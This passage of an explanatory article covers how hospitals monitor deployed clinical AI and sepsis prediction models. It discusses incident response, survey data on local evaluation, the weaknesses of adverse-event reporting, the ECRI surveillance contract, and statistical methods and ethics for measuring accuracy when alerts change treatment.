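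Suspending a model can create a new risk if staff rely on it. Before switching off the sepsis alert, the hospital should make sure nurses on every ward have resumed routine screening. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the same warning about AI judges that block unsafe notes or send urgent cases to a clinician.

Rolling back to the previous version helps only if the update caused the problem. If a new analyser caused it, the old version will receive the same faulty readings. At the Montreal Heart Institute, if the model breaches the fairness limits, the hospital returns it to silent running and validates it again. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the hospital rolls the model back.

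The response depends on the cause. Mayo changed its routing rules so that the renamed MRI scans reached the right algorithm again, and began developing a new artery model that could handle the larger images. Weekly runs of another algorithm, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy, had dropped to zero after a change in the clinic's technical systems. A different model already in use could do the same job, so Mayo retired the algorithm instead of repairing it. These cases show that monitoring can find broken connections and failed runs. They are weaker evidence that it can find a gradual loss of accuracy, because Mayo has experts' corrected outlines for only three of its algorithms.

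Finally, the hospital should tell users what happened, which patients it affected and what has changed. At Mayo, staff tell the person who reported a fault when they have fixed it. Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a failing tool before the monitoring does, and that a short on-screen message may not be enough after a major revision or a long pause. If the sepsis model missed cases for six weeks, the hospital should also list the patients the model scored in that time, so that doctors can check on those still in the hospital's care.

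### Who watches

In the ONC survey for 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were accountable in 60% and IT staff in 41%. About three-quarters named more than one group. Involving several groups can bring in more expertise, but each may assume that another is checking the performance charts, so every model also needs one named person who receives its alarms.

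In the same survey, 58% of hospitals said they monitored all or most of their models after launch, and 20% said they monitored some or a few. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the chief information officer typically filled in the survey.

Many hospitals don't check predictive models on their own patients. According to MedTech Dive, a study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of American hospitals that used these models in 2023 had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 56% had not evaluated them for bias. ONC's figures from the same year's survey are higher, with 80% of hospitals evaluating accuracy and 73% evaluating bias. The difference may come from how hospitals were counted, because ONC's figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models are close to the study's, at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

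*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The hospitals least able to monitor a model may therefore be the ones that rely most on the supplier's claims about it.

Larger budgets don't guarantee that health-care organisations have the right tools for testing AI. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that used AI tools from outside suppliers, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing platform. Some leaders took validation to mean checking that a tool fitted into the working day,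 while others included accuracy and drift over time.

### Why adverse-event reports miss gradual decline

The main national safety net for medical devices in the United States is MAUDE, a database where manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products may not have been the least safe, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and their makers may have reported more diligently.

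The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional. About 91% were classed as malfunctions. The two classed as deaths both involved the glucose monitor, and both indicated that the device was not to blame.

The main problem with these reports is that each describes one event, and better forms wouldn't fix that. Babic and colleagues describe a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That prediction may have been reasonable, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no single case among the 70 healthy patients proves it. Likewise, if a sepsis model's correct alerts dropped from 40 to 32 per 100, there would be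 no single event to report.

Other failures go unreported because nobody sees them as failures. For example, doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes in their training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance. They also discuss replacing the system of event reports.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no entry in MAUDE or in the safety notices published by 18 European countries, so these public reports had given no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices. The problems most often reported for recalled devices concerned how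 people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected output.

### The ECRI contract

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, announced an FDA-funded contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices in American hospitals. ECRI will recruit hospitals to an advisory group, analyse 12 months of performance data from the devices they use, and publish the results on a public website. It will also test selected devices in its laboratory.

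This design could detect problems that MAUDE can't, because it would cover many patients at once and compare the same device across hospitals. If a device's sensitivity fell at one site, the cause would probably be local data or practice. A drop at every site in the same month would more likely come from a software update.

Much depends on details missing from ECRI's announcement, including how many hospitals and devices will be involved, which measures of accuracy the system will use, and where the confirmed diagnoses will come from. If the diagnoses come from language models reading reports, the system will need the corrections described above. The hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that already monitor their devices well.

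Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start after that, full results won't be available before spring 2028. The contract covers medical devices, so a hospital that has built its own sepsis model will still have to monitor it without outside help.

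## Measuring accuracy when predictions change treatment

A hospital can misjudge its sepsis model even if it waits for every diagnosis and counts every case correctly. To measure the model's accuracy, it needs to know how many flagged patients would have developed sepsis without the alert. Once staff treat a patient early, nobody can observe whether that patient would have.

In the self-defeating loop described earlier, early treatment cut the share of alerts that looked right from 40% to 20%. A model that had become worse at recognising sepsis could produce the same fall and trigger the same control-chart alarm. The hospital therefore can't tell from the alarm alone whether the model is failing and needs repair, or is useful and should be left alone.

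### Hiding some alerts at random

The hospital can find out which it has by hiding some alerts. The model scores all 1,000 patients and flags 200, as usual. The software then shows staff the alerts for 100 of those 200 patients, chosen at random. It stores the other 100 alerts without showing them, and staff care for those patients as they would without the model. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally ill at the start.

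| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Develop sepsis | 20 | 40 |

In the hidden group, 40% develop sepsis, the same share as before release, so the model is as accurate as it was then. The gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups is the benefit of the alert, or one case prevented for every five alerts shown.

The hospital can also recover the model's sensitivity. Each patient whose flag was hidden represents two flagged patients, so the 40 cases in that group represent 80. Another 20 cases occurred among patients the model didn't flag, so the model flagged 80 of 100 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. If the hospital had pooled all its records, it would have counted 60 flagged cases out of 80 and reported 75%.

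Other results would call for other responses:

| Sepsis, alert hidden | Sepsis, alert shown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | The model is as accurate as before and the alert prevents half the cases |
| 40% | 40% | The model is as accurate as before, but the alert changes nothing |
| 20% | 20% | Fewer flagged patients are at risk, and the alert changes nothing |
| 20% | 10% | Fewer flagged patients are at risk, but the alert still prevents half the cases |

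In the last two rows, the hospital would still have to check whether the model had got worse or sepsis had become rarer.

One month of data gives only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50% for the hidden group, and from about 8 to 32 points for the benefit of the alert. Hiding alerts also meant that about 20 patients developed sepsis that an alert would have prevented. Most other methods are designed to get the same information while hiding fewer alerts or none.

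### Scoring only untreated patients

The simplest method is to leave out the patients whom staff treated early and score the model on the rest. The result is misleading because staff tend to treat the sickest patients early. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged patients look seriously ill, and 60 of those would develop sepsis without early treatment. The other 100 look only slightly unwell, and 20 of those would develop it.

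| Flagged patients | Treated early | Left untreated | Sepsis among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who look seriously ill | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 who look slightly unwell | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 30 |

Only 30% of the untreated patients develop sepsis, so the alerts look less accurate than they are. Measured sensitivity is 60% (30 of 50) instead of 80%. If staff trust the model more and treat 90 of the sicker patients, the share of untreated patients who develop sepsis falls to about 25%, although the model hasn't changed.

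*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) shows when a hospital can still use untreated patients to measure a model's accuracy. The hospital must track calibration, comparing patients with the same predicted risk over time, instead of an overall figure such as AUROC, and one of two conditions must also hold.

The first condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how ill the patient really is. If staff recorded a reason for their decision, such as the patient's appearance, the hospital can adjust for it by comparing only patients who are alike in that respect.

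Under the second condition, staff can act on information they never recorded, as long as this distorts the figures by the same amount throughout. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would develop sepsis without treatment, but only 30% of those whom staff leave untreated do. If the 30% later falls to 20% and the gap is still 10 points, the true rate has also fallen by 10 points. The hospital can tell that something has changed, but not how accurate the model is.

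In simulations, heavy reliance on the model could hide its decline. When the model's error grew mainly among the highest-risk patients and clinicians treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk, the chart took much longer to raise an alarm, because few of the affected patients were left untreated. The chart was also less likely to detect the decline when clinicians changed whom they treated just as the model declined, with its chance of detection falling by 30% in this worst case.

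Feng and colleagues also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model predicted nausea and vomiting after the operation, and patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change began that May. The researchers had set the chart to have a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they assumed that the first condition held. One possible cause they list is a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. If that change also affected which patients received the drugs, the alarm may partly reflect that selection rather than a change in the model's accuracy.

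### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

A hospital that knows how likely staff were to treat each patient can correct for their treatment choices by weighting each untreated patient by one divided by the chance of going untreated. In the table above, an untreated patient who looks seriously ill had a 25% chance of going untreated and counts as four patients. One who looks slightly unwell had a 75% chance and counts as 1.33. The 15 cases in the first row become 60 and the 15 in the second become 20, which gives 80 cases among 200 patients, or the correct 40%.

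The method becomes unreliable when staff treat almost all patients of a certain kind. If they treated 98 of the 100 sicker patients, the two untreated patients would each count as 50, and a single diagnosis would move the estimate by 25 points. If they treated all 100, there would be no untreated patients to weight. Such high treatment rates become more likely as a model improves and staff rely on it more. The hospital also has to know every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and it can't confirm from the data that it does.

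*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where doctors may respond by booking a follow-up appointment. It compared three measures a hospital could track: the overall share of correct predictions, the same share within chosen groups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group. For each measure, it used either records of doctors' own decisions or data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up.

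A chart that ignored the effect of treatment performed inconsistently across the 12 scenarios. It was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other scenarios. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, charting overconfident predictions worked best, and it needed no weights. Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients who didn't, because randomising reduced their number.

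The researchers consider it reasonable to chart this model's overconfidence using doctors' ordinary decisions. A hospital would then not have to randomise anyone, but it would still need to have recorded the reasons for treatment. The chart is also hard to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the model has got worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

### Using both groups in a trial

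When a hospital randomises treatment, the usual practice is to score the model only on the untreated group, which discards more than half the data if most patients were treated. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a way to use both groups.

Averaging the AUROC of the treated and untreated groups gives a biased answer. A model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most will look inaccurate in the treated group, because the treatment has prevented the outcome in those patients. The average can therefore favour the worse of two models.

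Chen and colleagues correct the treated group in two ways and average the results. The first uses the untreated group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case, whatever happened after treatment. The second adjusts each treated patient's actual outcome by the estimated effect of the treatment on similar patients.

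They tested the new method on a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, where staff phoned a random 58% of patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model was better than LACE, the score it already used. The usual method needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that Epic's model was better, and the new method needed 200.

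The saving depends on good estimates of risk. In a sample of 200, only about 84 patients would be untreated, and the method has to use their data to estimate what would have happened to the rest without treatment. Chen and colleagues advise checking the risk estimates carefully first.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes at all

Some hospitals may not need any of these corrections, because staff ignore the alerts or the treatment has little effect. *Actions Have Consequences* sets out a test for this. It gives patients a prediction at random, then compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. If the rates are p and q, the number of patients needed in each group is about

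n = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

For the ward, with rates of 40% and 20%, this gives a bare minimum of 41 patients per group. With 41, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 82 per group.

The number of patients needed grows fast as the effect shrinks. If alerts cut sepsis only from 40% to 38%, the formula gives about 4,570 patients per group, or nearly four years of alerts on this ward. The paper calls such cases "regions of indistinguishability". The hospital then can't rule out a small effect, but such a small effect would barely distort its accuracy figures.

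The test was designed for use before a model exists, with random predictions. A hospital could not tell staff at random that patients were about to develop sepsis, but it could make the same comparison by hiding half of the real alerts. The calculation also assumes that alerts affect every patient in the same way. If they help some patients and harm others, the benefits and harms could cancel out and the test would find no effect.

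### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

The regression discontinuity design described earlier doesn't require a hospital to hide any alerts. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running a hospital's own models inside its patient records, suggests this design for alerts that appear only above a certain risk.

Suppose a sepsis model triggers an alert at a predicted risk of 10%. Of 100 patients who score just below that, 10 develop sepsis, and of 100 who score just above it, five do. The 10% rate below the threshold shows that the model is still well calibrated at that point, and the gap suggests that the alert halves the risk. But with only 100 patients on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of five. Few patients score so close to the threshold, so the hospital may need many months to collect enough data.

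Updating the model or moving the threshold complicates the comparison. The method that Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues developed for this, described earlier, also worked in a simulation where the outcome was a measurement rather than an event. In that simulation, the true effect of a cholesterol drug at the final threshold was a fall of 1.7 mg/dL, and the method estimated a fall of 2.0 (confidence interval 1.0 to 3.1). The method requires that patients with similar scores under every version of the model would have had similar outcomes on average.

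### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Another solution is to build models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment. A model could estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack with a drug and without it. The hospital could then compare treated patients' outcomes with the first estimate and untreated patients' outcomes with the second.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that arises when doctors use such a model repeatedly. Suppose a patient with a 20% risk and a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts a drug that lowers the pressure to 130 and cuts the risk by a fifth, to 16%. At the next visit, the model's inputs include both the drug and the lower pressure, so it may subtract the benefit twice and give a risk of about 13% instead of 16%.

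They propose three models. The first keeps using the blood pressure from before treatment, so it counts the treatment's benefit only once. The second represents each treatment by its effect on risk factors such as blood pressure and weight, so it can handle diet and exercise as well as drugs. The third makes an ordinary prediction at the first visit and uses known treatment effects only for changes after that.

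On the records of 4 million people in the UK, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points for the second model and 0.1 for the third. Those figures are evidence that the model fits what happened to people under the treatment they had, but not that its predictions of what would have happened under different treatment are right. Those predictions depend on the treatment effects the researchers put in. The approach suits heart disease, where trials have measured those effects. It would be harder to apply to sepsis, where a patient's condition changes by the hour and doctors may not record why they gave antibiotics.

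### The dispute over withholding alerts

Hiding alerts at random needs the fewest assumptions, but some patients then go without a warning that might help them. Researchers who study model updates call these patients a *hold-out set*. They want one mainly for clean retraining data, since treatment alters the outcomes a new version learns from, but data from the same patients can also be used to measure the current model's accuracy.

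Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that it may be unethical not to have a hold-out set, because withholding scores harms only the patients in the set, whereas an inaccurate score harms everyone who comes after them. Their example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Aspirin prevents the outcome the score predicts, so the score is open to the self-defeating loop. Under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-sized hold-out set grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has only four times as much harm.

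The objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor's duty is to the patient being treated. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that a doctor who has an accurate score is obliged to consider it. They still favour hold-out sets in general, because without them scores get worse for everybody. But they warn that withholding a score may be unjustifiable, even with patients' consent, if doing so could seriously harm them.

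A model that learns from patients who consent to having their scores withheld may fit other patients badly, because people who volunteer differ from those who don't. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions treats neighbouring patients alike, but it makes care depend on where people live. Choosing patients at random gives the best data, but some of them lose a possible benefit without having agreed to it.

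Health systems have already randomised care in this way. In the Michigan trial, 42% of patients went without a phone call that the hospital already offered. The university's review board waived consent and classed the trial as quality improvement because it randomised a service already in use. Chislett and colleagues, who write mainly about the UK, think consent may be ethically necessary before anyone withholds a score, so they might not have accepted the waiver.

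NYU Langone Health in New York has made such tests routine, and now has a team that runs quick randomised trials of measures such as alerts to doctors and calls to discharged patients. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) reports that the hospital showed doctors millions of alerts in one year and made about 19,000 of these calls. In one trial, NYU Langone (2024) compared an alert about preventing blood clots that appeared to everyone who opened the chart with a version that only two of the patient's clinicians saw. The new version produced 80 fewer alerts a day, with no increase in clots. This is an easier case than hiding a sepsis alert, because somebody still saw every warning.

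The case for withholding an alert from some patients is strongest when nobody knows whether it works. Doctors then can't say which group is better off, and the alert may be harming patients, for example by leading doctors to give antibiotics to people without sepsis. This uncertainty is common. *Clinical deployment environments* counts only 66 randomised studies of machine learning in health among the 350,000 studies on the ClinicalTrials.gov register in 2020.

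The case for hiding alerts weakens quickly once the evidence shows that they help. On the example ward, the first month's results already make it unlikely that the alert does nothing. If the hospital kept hiding half of the alerts to get a more precise figure, about 20 more patients would develop sepsis every month. Hiding 10% would reduce this to about four extra cases a month, but the hospital would need five months to see 100 patients whose alerts were hidden, so the total harm would be the same. For a condition as dangerous as sepsis, the hospital should show every alert once it knows that they help, and accept a less certain measure of accuracy. It could reasonably keep hiding a few alerts if they were only reminders about missed check-ups.

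### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A new alert that may or may not help | Hide it for a random half of flagged patients | Enough patients, and staff who can't see the hidden alerts |
| Staff who see some alerts would watch all patients more closely | Randomise whole wards or clinicians | Many wards |
| A finished trial with few patients | Combine the treated and untreated groups | Good estimates of risk without treatment |
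| Nobody knows whether staff act on the predictions | Compare outcomes with and without the alert | An effect large enough to detect |
| A proven alert for a dangerous condition | Weight untreated patients by their chance of treatment, or chart overconfident predictions | A record of why staff treated each patient. Weighting also needs some untreated patients of every kind |
| The hospital needs only a warning of change | Track calibration among untreated patients | No change in how staff choose whom to treat |
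| A score that strictly decides who gets treatment | Compare patients just above and just below the threshold | Many patients near the threshold, and a copy of every past version |
| Repeated visits over years, with treatments that trials have measured | Predict the risk under each treatment | Correct treatment effects |
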